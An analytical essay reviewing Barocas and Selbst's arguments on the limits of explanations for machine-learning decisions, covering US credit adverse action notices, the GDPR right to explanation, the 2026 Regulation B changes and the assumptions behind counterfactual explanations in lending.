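# Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst on the limits of machine explanations

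## The two works and the explanations that law requires

Solon Barocas (in 2019 at Microsoft Research and Cornell University) and Andrew Selbst (then at the University of California, Los Angeles) study how the law should treat decisions that computers make about people. Many of these decisions now rely on a model, which is a rule learned from data that turns facts about a person into a score or a decision. For example, a lender enters an applicant's income, debts and length of employment (the model's features) and gets a prediction of whether she will repay. The lender is the decision maker and the applicant is the decision subject. If the lender rejects her, she will want an explanation. Scholars have mostly argued about which kinds of explanation are useful and which are technically possible, while Barocas and Selbst ask what an explanation achieves once someone has it.

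In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that a description of a model's rules does not show whether the rules are justified, and that people usually rely on intuition to decide whether they are. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), which Barocas and Selbst wrote with the computer scientist Manish Raghavan for a 2020 conference, examines the narrower practice of giving explanations that point to a few features and withhold the rest. The three call these feature-highlighting explanations, and argue that their usefulness depends on assumptions that people easily overlook and rarely defend.

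### What sets machine learning apart

Critics tend to use "secret," "opaque," "unintelligible" and "black box" interchangeably when they describe algorithms. Selbst and Barocas distinguish these complaints, adapting a taxonomy by the researcher Jenna Burrell.

Some problems are about secrecy. People may not know that anyone is scoring them, often because the scoring company sells to other businesses and never deals with consumers. Or they know about the score, but the company won't tell them how it works, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming it. Lack of expertise is a separate problem. Even if a company publishes its source code, most people cannot read it. These problems are real but not unique to machine learning, since a loan officer can also follow rules that are kept secret.

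Even if the lender discloses everything and the reader is an expert, the model may still be inscrutable, meaning that its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent for a person to follow. The test is whether someone can work out in her head what score a given set of facts would produce. Four mathematical properties affect how easy that is. In a linear model, each extra $1,000 of income adds the same number of points at any income level. In a monotonic model, the size of the gain may vary, but if more income helps one applicant, it never hurts another. In a continuous model, a small change in a feature never makes the score jump. The fourth property is dimensionality, the number of features, which matters because a person can graph two or three variables but can't picture five hundred.

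A model can pass this test easily and still be baffling. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which style of shoe to advertise to someone by the fruit she most often eats for breakfast. The rule might be one line long and easy to apply, such as showing boots to people who eat bananas, but no one could say why it should work. A model like this is nonintuitive, meaning that its rules may be clear but rest on relationships for which no one can give a sensible reason. More disclosure does not help, because everything has already been disclosed.

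Selbst and Barocas chose the word "nonintuitive" with some care. "Counterintuitive" suggests a result opposite to what one expected, and "unintuitive" a result that surprises people but makes sense once somebody explains it. Both words apply when people have an intuition, even if a wrong one, but in the fruit and shoe examples they have none. A model must be understandable before anyone can find it intuitive, but a short, understandable model can still be strange if it uses strange features.

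Selbst and Barocas argue that a model built on causes instead of correlations would not necessarily make sense to people. A person's action may depend on mood, sleep, food and rational choice all at once, and careful experiments can find causes as elaborate and unexpected as any correlation. They think critics are really objecting to correlations that fit no familiar causal story, and familiar stories can be wrong. On their account, a causal model would add only more reliable prediction, which will not satisfy people who already reject accuracy as a justification.

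That claim is a little too strong. A causal model would also help an applicant predict what will happen if she changes something about herself. Barocas and colleagues rely on this in the later paper, where they hold that advice to change a feature is dependable only if the model uses features that are directly part of the causal mechanism. But the narrower claim still holds, since proof that breakfast fruit somehow causes a taste in shoes would not make the connection any less odd.

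### Reasons for a refusal: US credit notices

Lawmakers dealt with inscrutable decisions in consumer credit long before machine learning. A traditional credit-scoring system gives an applicant points for each fact about her, adds them up and bases the decision on the total. Two federal statutes govern the practice. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 originally governed who could see credit reports and how accurate they had to be. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion, marital status and several other characteristics. It also introduced the adverse action notice, in which a lender that refuses credit, or offers it on worse terms, must give the applicant specific reasons. Selbst and Barocas call this an outcome-based explanation, which states the facts that mattered to one decision but not the rules behind it.

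Regulation B, which implements the 1974 act, requires a lender to state its principal reasons for refusing credit. The lender cannot just say that the applicant did not reach its passing score. A sample form attached to the regulation lists 23 reasons to tick, such as "no credit file", "length of employment" and "bankruptcy", and has a last box for "other". Most lenders keep to the form because using it properly counts as compliance, but they may not tick a box that only roughly fits. Under the form's instructions, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a lender that looks only at bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not the vaguer "insufficient credit references".

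Notices usually give no more than four reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to list the key factors that lowered a credit score they used, and caps that list at four, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers, has no such cap. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says only that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It also says the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough, without adding that the residence was too short. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it even if the applicant cannot see what the car has to do with repaying a loan, but need not explain the connection.

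Congress wanted these notices to tell consumers that a lender had decided against them, to teach them how to get a different result, and to prevent discrimination, on the theory that a lender who must explain a refusal will hesitate to refuse someone out of bigotry. The notice itself achieves the first aim. On the second, Selbst and Barocas draw on two cases from Winnie Taylor's *Meeting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Specificity Requirement* (1980).

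One example is an invented scorecard with eight features, including whether the applicant owns her home, whether she has a telephone there and her occupation. She misses the passing mark by one point. A better answer on any of the eight would have got her the loan, so any of them could equally be called the principal reason. Listing all eight would tell her very little, and any choice of four would be arbitrary.

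Taylor's other scorecard, a real one, gave 39 points to applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 to those there between six months and a year and five months, and 27 to those there between a year and a half and three years and five months. Applicants did not get back to 39 until they had stayed seven and a half years. Suppose someone who has been at her address for two years falls ten points short and receives a notice that reads "length of residence". Her quickest remedy is to move house, which would gain her 12 points at once, but she will conclude from the notice that she should stay put. The lender has given a true reason and complied with the law, yet she is worse informed than if it had given no reason. Printing the full schedule of points for every feature would prevent this mistake but would probably overwhelm her.

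Selbst and Barocas concede that modern credit models do not seem to be as tangled as this scorecard from around 1980, probably because of the notice laws. Lenders have kept to fewer features and simpler methods, and often force their models to be monotonic so that reasons are easy to generate. The scorecard therefore shows what a list of reasons can hide, but it is not evidence of what the typical lender does today. It is more relevant where decision makers do not limit their models in these ways.

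Notices are less effective against discrimination. A lender that used race outright would have to lie on the form, which is some deterrent. But a lender could knowingly use a feature that stands in for race and cite that feature truthfully. Notices also don't reveal disparate impact, a neutral rule's disproportionate harm to a protected group, which is unlawful under some statutes unless the decision maker can justify it. A refused applicant sees only her own decision, so she cannot tell how often the lender refuses other people like her, and without knowing the lender's rules she cannot even guess.

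The duty to send notices still stands, although the CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on how the duty applies to complex models. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a lender must give the specific reasons for a refusal even if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them accurately. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that it withdrew this circular on May 12, 2025, together with a 2023 circular on the proper use of the sample forms. The withdrawal did not change the statute or the regulation. A new rule amended Regulation B from July 21, 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), which include the removal of disparate impact, affects the notices. In August 2026 the official commentary still required lenders to disclose the actual reasons for a refusal, with no exception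 for models too complex to yield any.

### The logic involved: the GDPR

European law starts with the system's rules. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a statute authorizes, or to which the person has explicitly consented. A decision maker that relies on contract or consent must at least let that person bring in a human being, give their point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 and 14 require organizations to tell people about such processing, and Article 15 lets people ask about it. All three entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

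Selbst and Barocas read that phrase as a demand for a logic-based explanation, a description of the rules by which a system decides. Such an explanation makes both of the old scorecards easier to handle. The applicant who missed by one point would learn that there were eight features, what each was worth, and how close she came. The odd residence schedule fits into a paragraph, and she could see from it that moving would help. This works only if someone can describe the rules in a form that a person can follow, which an inscrutable model prevents. Discrimination also remains a problem, because an applicant could now see an openly objectionable rule but could only guess at how a neutral-looking one affects different groups.

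For years scholars disputed whether these articles amount to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the matter on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency did not refuse the contract, but in 2023 the same court had ruled, in a case about the agency SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* recounts.

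The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. An Austrian court found this was not enough. When she tried to enforce that ruling, the administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert. The expert wanted the agency to hand over the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores covering the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

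The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The organization must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard, because she could not follow either. Complexity does not excuse an organization from explaining. The CFPB had given American lenders a similar answer, then withdrew it. An organization that claims a trade secret must show the protected information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests case by case, and Austria may not keep a general rule that secrecy prevails.

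The judgment also touches on the kind of explanation that the later paper examines. Under it, the Vienna court could find that telling CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result is sufficiently transparent and intelligible for profiling like hers. That is in substance a counterfactual explanation, which states a small change in features that would have changed the decision. The judges permit this kind of explanation but do not require it. Permitting it fits awkwardly with the view that the GDPR demands the rules themselves, because a counterfactual is about one outcome and can leave the rules undisclosed. It is less clear whether a counterfactual would suffice without an account of the procedure behind the decision, since the duty to explain that procedure remains. An applicant scored on Taylor's residence schedule might learn that she would have passed had she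 moved in last month, but not why newcomers should be a better risk.

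## Why an explained decision may still be unjustified

If the lender gave an applicant its whole residence schedule and she understood every line, she could work out her score but still not know whether the lender should score people that way. How much this matters depends on why she wanted the explanation.

### Three reasons for wanting an explanation

Selbst and Barocas find three reasons in the debate for wanting explanations, one of which is respect for persons. People feel powerless before a process they cannot understand, like the bureaucracy in Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*. Work by Tom Tyler, a scholar of procedural justice, suggests that people may even accept a ruling against them as fair if the procedure showed them respect. Selbst and Barocas agree that explanation has this value but set it aside, partly because they feel they lack the expertise to discuss it properly. They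 also find it hard to apply, because an appeal to dignity does not settle whether to use an explainable model or a more accurate but inscrutable one, or what kind of explanation would be enough.

Explanations can also help people act, which is one aim of American credit notices. Selbst and Barocas think this is valuable, but they object that it takes the decision maker's rules as given and only teaches people how to satisfy them. A lender might, for example, mark down renters and tell a refused applicant so. If she is still renting when she applies again, the second refusal looks like her own failure, and no one has asked the lender why renting should count. Responsibility for the bad outcome has shifted from the system's designers to the applicant. Selbst and Barocas see the same problem in privacy notices, which leave each user to protect herself against companies far more powerful than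 she is.

The remaining reason to explain a decision is that it lets people judge the basis for the decision. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that being able to interpret a model at least allows people to debate whether its use is justified, which they couldn't do otherwise. Selbst and Barocas also want to make that debate possible, but their main argument is about what happens once it begins.

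### The argument from intuition

Barocas and Selbst argue that rules against discrimination require a decision maker to have an acceptable basis for its decisions. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a model can predict well by reproducing the effects of past discrimination. An explanation only describes the basis for a decision. Whether it is outcome-based or logic-based, it does not include a reason for using the model's rules.

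People use intuition to judge whether an explained decision is justified. They compare a feature with what they know of the world, and approve or object. This works well when the feature is plainly sensible or plainly wrong. Intuition doesn't help when a pattern is reliable but strange, and lenders and employers value machine learning largely because it finds patterns no one would have thought of. Selbst and Barocas conclude that explanation is necessary, because nobody can assess a rule that defies inspection, but not enough to justify a decision.

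Their best-known example is a model trained on the records of pneumonia patients, which Rich Caruana and colleagues found had linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Asthma patients did die less often, because they watch their breathing and so came to the hospital early, where staff treated them as high-risk and gave them faster and closer care. But a hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that was keeping these patients alive. Anyone who knew a little about asthma could see that something was wrong, provided the model was simple enough to read.

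Selbst and Barocas then suppose that the model had linked the risk to skin cancer instead of asthma. Doctors have expectations about asthma and pneumonia because asthma affects breathing, but they have none about skin cancer and pneumonia. They could lose a discovery by removing the pattern, or keep an error as dangerous as the one about asthma. Even in the real case, intuition only led the researchers to suspect a problem. To find out what had gone wrong, they needed to know how the hospital treated its patients, which no description of the model contains.

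Another standard example uses LIME, which explains one output of a complex model by building a simpler model that behaves similarly near that case. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and showed that the model relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background. Snow is not part of a wolf, and the mistake seems easy to explain because wolves tend to live in snowy places. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas both remembered the finding but disagreed about which animal had the snow, and had to look it up. A story linking snow to huskies would have convinced them equally well. The model is still flawed, because snow is a bad way to identify either animal, but their confusion suggests that an explanation can be convincing without proving much.

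Kim discusses a study which found that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Kim thought this was either a coincidence or the result of some unobserved trait. The chief analytics officer of the company involved said that installing Firefox shows that someone is an informed consumer who makes active choices. That is plausible, but if the study had found the opposite, someone would have said that people who fiddle with their software are restless and soon leave. An employer that had to justify using browser choice could easily produce a story like these, but it would not be evidence that using browser choice was fair.

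### Banning what no one can explain

Some lawyers would forbid models from relying on strange patterns. According to Selbst and Barocas, Kim would make a model illegal if it has a disparate impact and nobody can explain why its features should bear on the outcome. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich reach a similar rule by imagining an employer whose model sorts job applicants by musical taste, which correlates with both job performance and membership in a protected group. If the employer cannot explain what music has to do with the work, Grimmelmann and Westreich would have the court presume that the model is using music as a stand-in for the group unless the employer proves otherwise. A Federal Reserve advisory similarly recommended that lenders use features with a "nexus" to creditworthiness.

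Selbst and Barocas reply that an unidentified trait may affect both musical taste and job performance. The ban would then deprive the employer of a legitimate predictor only because no one had explained the connection. They also warn that a lender forced to give up a strange model with a small disparate impact may return to a familiar one with a larger impact.

The first reply is weaker than it looks. The presumption would sometimes rule out an acceptable model, but any presumption is sometimes wrong. When nobody knows why a pattern holds, someone has to bear the consequences, and there is a decent case that it should be the employer, which chose the model and holds the data. The warning about backfiring is more serious, though Selbst and Barocas offer no evidence of how often it would happen. They also concede that credit models already rely mostly on features with an intuitive link to default,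 such as past payment history. A ban would therefore have little effect on most lenders and would mainly burden newer firms that use unusual data to reach people whom traditional scoring leaves out.

### Asking the people who built the model

Selbst and Barocas's own remedy is to make developers record their choices and let outsiders examine the record. A lender has to decide what its model should predict, and a firm that wants to avoid defaults will choose a different target from one that wants the most profit per customer. The lender also chooses which data to pay for and what to do with the scores. One lender might automatically reject everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%, while a credit union that knows its members might send anyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. (Selbst and Barocas admit that real lenders don't work quite like this.) A predatory lender could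 even use an accurate prediction of default to find people with few other options and overcharge them, and people could see what was wrong with that without examining the model.

The record could be public. Selbst has proposed an algorithmic impact statement, based on the environmental impact statements that US federal law has required since 1970. Before using a model, a developer would publish the options it considered, including doing nothing, along with their likely effects and the reasons for its choice. The public could comment on a draft. Companies may resist revealing so much of their strategy, so Selbst and Barocas also consider records that stay private until a regulator or a court needs them. The GDPR already works roughly this way. Companies must assess high-risk data processing, but they can keep the assessment private unless the risk is serious enough that they must consult the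 regulator.

Barocas and Selbst use an imagined lawsuit to show the difference this would make. A lender scores applicants partly on social media data, which predicts default reliably, though no one can see why. Journalists discover that the model has a disparate impact by race, and rejected Black applicants sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The lender must show a business necessity for its method, and the applicants can still win if an equally effective method would do less harm.

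Their lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with repaying a loan. She can only answer that the two are correlated in the data, and under the rules that Kim, Grimmelmann and Westreich propose, the lender loses. She might have helped the lender win by suggesting that people with poor credit tend to have friends with poor credit. The court could have accepted that explanation, even though she would know she had made it up afterwards.

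With documentation, the court can ask why her team used the data at all. The records might show that the team tested the model with and without social media data and found that including it reduced the racial disparity. Or they might show that more intuitive features predicted just as well but were very expensive to collect. Selbst and Barocas do not say that a court should accept either reason, but they think it should at least hear both. Reducing the disparity looks like a good reason, while cost would need to be judged case by case. The records would also help the applicants, because they would list the alternatives the lender had considered and rejected.

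The lender writes the record, which is an obvious weakness. A team that expects a lawsuit can run ten comparisons and write up only the most favorable one. Lawyers can question the engineer under oath and demand her files, but only after somebody has found enough evidence to sue, which in this case took investigative journalists. Selbst and Barocas acknowledge a different limit, that some models will be hard to judge even with full documentation. They hope that as records accumulate, regulators will learn which flaws are common, and that failing to check for them will come to count as negligence.

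### What the 2026 credit rule does to the lawsuit

The imagined applicants can sue only if the credit statute allows disparate impact claims. In 2018 it was fair to assume that it did. The Supreme Court had never decided the question, but most of the federal appeals courts that had considered it allowed such claims, and Regulation B had said since 1977 that Congress intended them. The CFPB has now reversed its position in a rule of April 22, 2026, in force since July 21. The regulation now says that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", using an older name for disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, sets out the old and new wording in a hostile account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The law firm Husch Blackwell notes in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* that the agency had never taken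 this view before, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it.

Under the new rule, the case would probably end before the engineer testified. The applicants would have to prove that the lender intended to treat people differently by race. They would have one opening, because the official commentary still forbids neutral features that a lender designs or applies as proxies with that intention. Documentation could help them if it showed that the team chose social media data because of its racial pattern. But the lender would not have to explain why it needed the data or show whether a less harmful method existed, which the records were meant to answer. It would also have less reason to run the comparison.

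Courts may not accept the rule. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so the applicants could ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading. Two lawsuits challenge the rule directly. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down, though NCLC notes that the suit does not seek to suspend the rule in the meantime. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations filed the second in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

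Other laws still allow disparate impact claims. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other home loans, but not credit cards or unsecured personal loans. Applicants for those would need a state law, and NCLC counts California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong ones. The industry is fighting some of these laws as well. According to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the lenders' group argues that New Jersey's rule pushes its members toward race-conscious choices. Applicants can't expect much help from the federal government either, because the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The imagined lawsuit could still proceed, but its chances now depend heavily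 on the kind of loan and the state where the applicants live.

### Is explanation even necessary?

Selbst and Barocas hold that an explanation describes the basis of a decision and that people need this description to judge the decision. Later writers have challenged both claims.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that many explanations do not describe the model at all. Techniques like LIME explain a decision after it is made, by fitting a simple model to that one case. The simple model that fits one refused applicant may not fit the next, and as Nicholson Price points out in a 2025 review for Jotwell, people who compare notes may find that they received different rules. Babic and Cohen call such explanations insincere, because the reasons they give could have produced the decision but may not be the ones that did. An applicant can't safely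 plan around them, and no one can use them to decide whether the decision maker deserves blame. The problem is therefore worse than Selbst and Barocas suggest, since people may be using their intuition to judge a rule that the model never used. Babic and Cohen would rather use models simple enough to read from the start, and accept that these are sometimes less accurate.

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, is more accepting of simplified explanations. When a city council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that swayed the majority, and scans of the councillors' brains would not help them. Zerilli argues that a similar explanation is often enough for a machine's decision. It can treat the model as if it had beliefs and a goal, so long as this predicts what the model will do and the person judging it knows the field. If a tool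 for predicting reoffending linked high risk to Hispanic heritage and to having a sibling convicted for union picketing, a lawyer could challenge the score knowing only that.

The example works because everyone can see at once that those beliefs are objectionable. Intuition handles it well, as it does the asthma case. But even someone who knew everything about prudent lending would have no standard for judging the social media data. Zerilli claims only that such explanations are often sufficient, so he can be right about some models and Selbst and Barocas about others.

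In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) go further and argue that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient. They distinguish the reason that moves someone to act from a reason that makes the act right. A man who gives blood only to get a free test for an infection has a motive, but not a good reason, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. They argue that people subject to a decision need a good reason for it, whatever went on inside the model. They imagine a queue for kidneys in which an algorithm places 50 older White patients in poor health ahead of 50 young Black patients in good health. It is hard to see how anyone could justify that order, and we can judge this without examining the model.

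Babic and colleagues show that understanding is not enough for trust by describing a fully transparent organ-allocation algorithm that is fair except that it marks down patients who drive red sports cars. People who learned this would trust it less. But the example also weakens their claim that explanation is unnecessary, because hardly anyone would think to compare patients by the color of their cars without a description of the rules. Babic and colleagues also allow people to work out a justification after the decision. This suits an appeal court reviewing a judge's reasoning, but it would equally suit the engineer with her story about friends. They recognize the danger that justifications may serve only to placate people, and say that such justifications are not worth having.

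Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. She thinks that judging a decision often does require knowing the reasons behind it, and that automated systems have none. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long history of borrowing. The bank may value that history as a sign of responsible borrowing, or merely because it correlates with wealth, which is arguably less fair and could entrench inequality. Examining the model cannot show which reason applies. The bank might know, but banks usually keep such reasons private, and making them all public would demand more openness than anyone ever asked of a human bank manager. She therefore proposes judging automated decisions by their results, though she leaves open how well this would protect fairness or personal autonomy.

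Selbst and Barocas's documentation is meant to reveal the very reasons that Elanor Taylor expects to stay hidden. Her alternative, judging a lender by its results, has its own difficulty in American lending. The main legal means of doing so was disparate impact, a doctrine the CFPB has just removed from Regulation B. Even where that doctrine survives, a court that finds a disparity must still decide whether the lender had a good enough reason for its method, and to do that it needs to know what the developers considered and why.

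## What counterfactual explanations and principal reasons assume

Barocas and colleagues argue that a short explanation can fail a refused applicant even if the lender's rule is justified and she only wants to know what to do next. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to 10 times her years in her current job, and grants credit if the total is at least 70. An applicant who earns $45,000 and has held her job for two years scores 65, so the lender refuses her. Either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job would have been enough.

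### Two ways to choose the features

Counterfactual explanations began with websites. Martens and Provost used them to show which words had led a model to label a page as adult content, as Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) recount in *From What Ifs to Insights*. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, extended the idea to decisions about people. Their method searches for the nearest point with a different decision, meaning the set of feature values closest to the applicant's own that would have changed the result. They suggest measuring distance like this:

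distance = (change in income ÷ MAD of income) + (change in years ÷ MAD of years)

The sum has one term for each feature, and each change counts as positive whether the feature goes up or down. MAD is the median absolute deviation, which measures how much people differ on a feature. For income, it is the median of the gaps between each person's income and the median income in the data. Dividing a change by the MAD makes it count for less when people vary widely on that feature. Adding up the changes without squaring them also tends to produce answers that alter only one or two features, which are easier to explain.

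If the median absolute deviation is $5,000 for income and one year for time in the job, a $5,000 raise counts as a distance of 1 and six more months in the job counts as a distance of 0.5. Any mixture of the two falls in between. The lender would therefore tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been in her job six months longer.

The official commentary on Regulation B suggests two ways to find principal reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each feature with an average, either for applicants who just passed or for all applicants. The lender then names the features on which the applicant falls furthest below that average.

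The two comparisons can produce different reasons. The applicant has 45 points for income and 20 for time in her job. If applicants who barely pass average 60 and 12, she is 15 points behind them on income and 8 ahead on job time, so the reason is income. If all applicants average 50 and 30, she is 5 points behind on income and 10 behind on job time, so the reason is length of employment. Either notice would follow the commentary, but neither would show that she missed the passing mark by five points, because the comparisons don't use that mark. Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether lenders use these methods at all.

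A counterfactual explanation is advice about what would work next time, whereas a principal reason is what counted most against the applicant. The two can differ. Someone with a recent bankruptcy may have a right to know that it dominated the decision, even if the easiest way to get a loan is to ask for a smaller one.

Selbst and Barocas argued in 2018 that knowing a system's logic is enough, in theory, to teach people how to get a different result. The invented lender supports their claim, because anyone with its formula can test any plan. A feature-highlighting explanation withholds the formula. According to Barocas and colleagues, it is useful only if changes in features correspond to real actions, the training data can put different features on a common scale, the rest of the applicant's life does not matter, and the model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes.

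### Turning a feature into an action

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that $5,000 more income would have been enough. She finds a new job at $55,000, a raise of twice what she needed, and applies again. But her time in the job is now zero, so she scores 55 and the lender refuses her by a wider margin. If she had stayed and received a $2,500 raise after three months, she would have had 47.5 points for income and 22.5 for time in the job, exactly 70. The advice was true only if her time in the job stayed the same, and she may not have known that the lender considered it.

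Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats features as independent. They argue that counterfactuals are useful without accurate causal models, which are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. This is right for an applicant checking her file for mistakes, because correcting a wrongly recorded income changes nothing else. But it is a poor defense of using counterfactuals to advise her on what to do over the next six months, since changing one feature may also change others.

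In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) include the causal relationships between features that counterfactual explanations leave out. Recourse is a decision subject's ability to obtain a better decision by acting. They imagine someone with a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in the bank, whose lender requires salary plus five times savings to reach $225,000. The standard method would recommend raising her salary to $100,000 or her savings to $30,000. But if she saves 30% of her salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to her savings, which is enough to qualify. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, following a counterfactual is guaranteed to work only if the features a person changes do not affect any others.

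They also tried both methods on 50 people from a German credit dataset whom a model had marked as bad risks. By their measure, following the standard advice took 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. The standard method's advice for one 32-year-old man was to be 38, while the causal method's was to wait a year and borrow $800 less. Part of this advantage is built in, because the causal method can never do worse if its causal model is correct. Here the causal model was a set of straight-line relationships fitted to four features, and nobody checked whether real borrowers could follow the advice. Still, with even a rough causal model, the invented applicant would have been warned about changing jobs.

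Another response is to check each feature before putting it in a notice. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, calculate the share of possible changes to one feature that would get the applicant approved. An applicant with three loans could reduce them to two, one or none. If the model would approve her with two or none but not with one, the score is two thirds. A score of zero means no possible change to that feature alone would get her approved.

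Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public lending datasets and listed up to four reasons for each refusal. They chose the reasons with LIME and with SHAP, a popular method that assigns each feature a share of the prediction. One test used a simple linear model and data on 5,842 people from the credit-scoring company FICO. In that test, 41.0% of refused applicants could have won approval by changing one feature, 36.8% would have had to change at least two, and 22.2% could have done nothing to win approval. SHAP's list contained no feature that would help on its own in 77.3% of cases, and LIME's in 92.7%.

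Those last figures overstate the failure, because even a perfect list would have failed the 59% of applicants whom no single change could help. SHAP named something useful for a little over half of the rest. It did much worse on the German data, where one change would have been enough for 74.2% of the refused applicants but SHAP found a useful feature for none of them. Removing features that nobody can change, such as age, improved this but still left 65.1% of applicants without a useful reason.

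SHAP was not designed to give advice, and a feature that cannot help an applicant change the result may still be the real reason she was refused. It is a mistake to expect one list of features both to explain the refusal and to advise her. Cheon and colleagues would withhold explanations from people who cannot change the result and alert developers or regulators instead. American lenders must give reasons to everyone they refuse, so they could add responsiveness scores to their notices but could not use the scores to decide who gets a notice.

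Advice that changes the model's decision may also leave the applicant no more likely to repay. Shmueli and colleagues point out that a counterfactual explanation follows correlations in the training data, which may not be causal. An applicant who needs a larger bank balance could borrow from her family the week before she applies. Barocas and colleagues see this kind of gaming as another case of the gap between features and actions. The lender assumes she will save, though the model's inputs include her balance but not how she raised it.

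### Putting income and time on one scale

The lender recommended six more months because applicants in its data typically differed by one year in a job and by $5,000 in income, and it treated those differences as equal. Six months therefore counted as $2,500, a smaller change than a $5,000 raise. Suppose the same applicant goes to another lender that uses the same formula, but whose applicants' incomes vary more, so that a year counts as $20,000. Six months then counts as $10,000, and the lender recommends the $5,000 raise instead. The recommendation changes only because the other people in the data are different, and they have no bearing on which option is easier for her.

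Wachter and colleagues called their scale a "sensible first choice" that others should adapt to the task, and their own test shows how much the results depend on it. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score, then asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. When they squared the changes without rescaling them, the method raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and lowered another's from 3.7 to minus 1.6. With their scale, the median absolute deviation, the method kept earlier grades the same and changed the exam scores. This removed the absurd answers, but the scale still did not measure whether a student would find it easier to improve an exam score or a grade.

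In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue that no formula can remove this problem, because "similar" is vague and people can rank alternatives by similarity in many defensible ways. Barocas and colleagues would measure a change by the money, effort or time it requires. That is closer to what an applicant cares about, but the requirements differ from person to person, and she may struggle to describe all her constraints.

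More seriously, Barocas and colleagues warn that the search for easy changes can hide reliance on race or other fixed traits, because advice leaves out whatever the applicant cannot change. Suppose the lender secretly takes five points off applicants of one race. A woman of that race who earns $50,000 and has two years in her job should score 70, but she scores 65. The lender can truthfully tell her that six more months in her job would have been enough. She will conclude that she applied too early, although she would have got the loan without the deduction. A statement of grounds, unlike advice, should put fixed traits such as race first.

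Wachter and colleagues accept part of this. In their law school test, the counterfactuals for Black students included changing their race to white, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race. But they caution that a counterfactual that doesn't change race does not show that race was irrelevant. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that it makes sense to imagine the same person with a different race and everything else unchanged, since race is tied to so much of a person's life. Their objection is strong against claims about what would have happened to that person but weaker against testing a model, because anyone with access can change the entry for race and see whether the prediction changes. That test won't detect a lender's use of another feature as a stand-in for race.

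### The rest of the applicant's life

The applicant may have been planning to leave her job for one with better health insurance. If she stays six months to get a loan, she gives up the better job, a loss the lender's calculation did not include. A raise would help her in many ways besides credit, so it could be the better choice even if it is harder to get. Barocas and colleagues argue that a lender cannot pick the most useful feature without knowing about the applicant's other goals.

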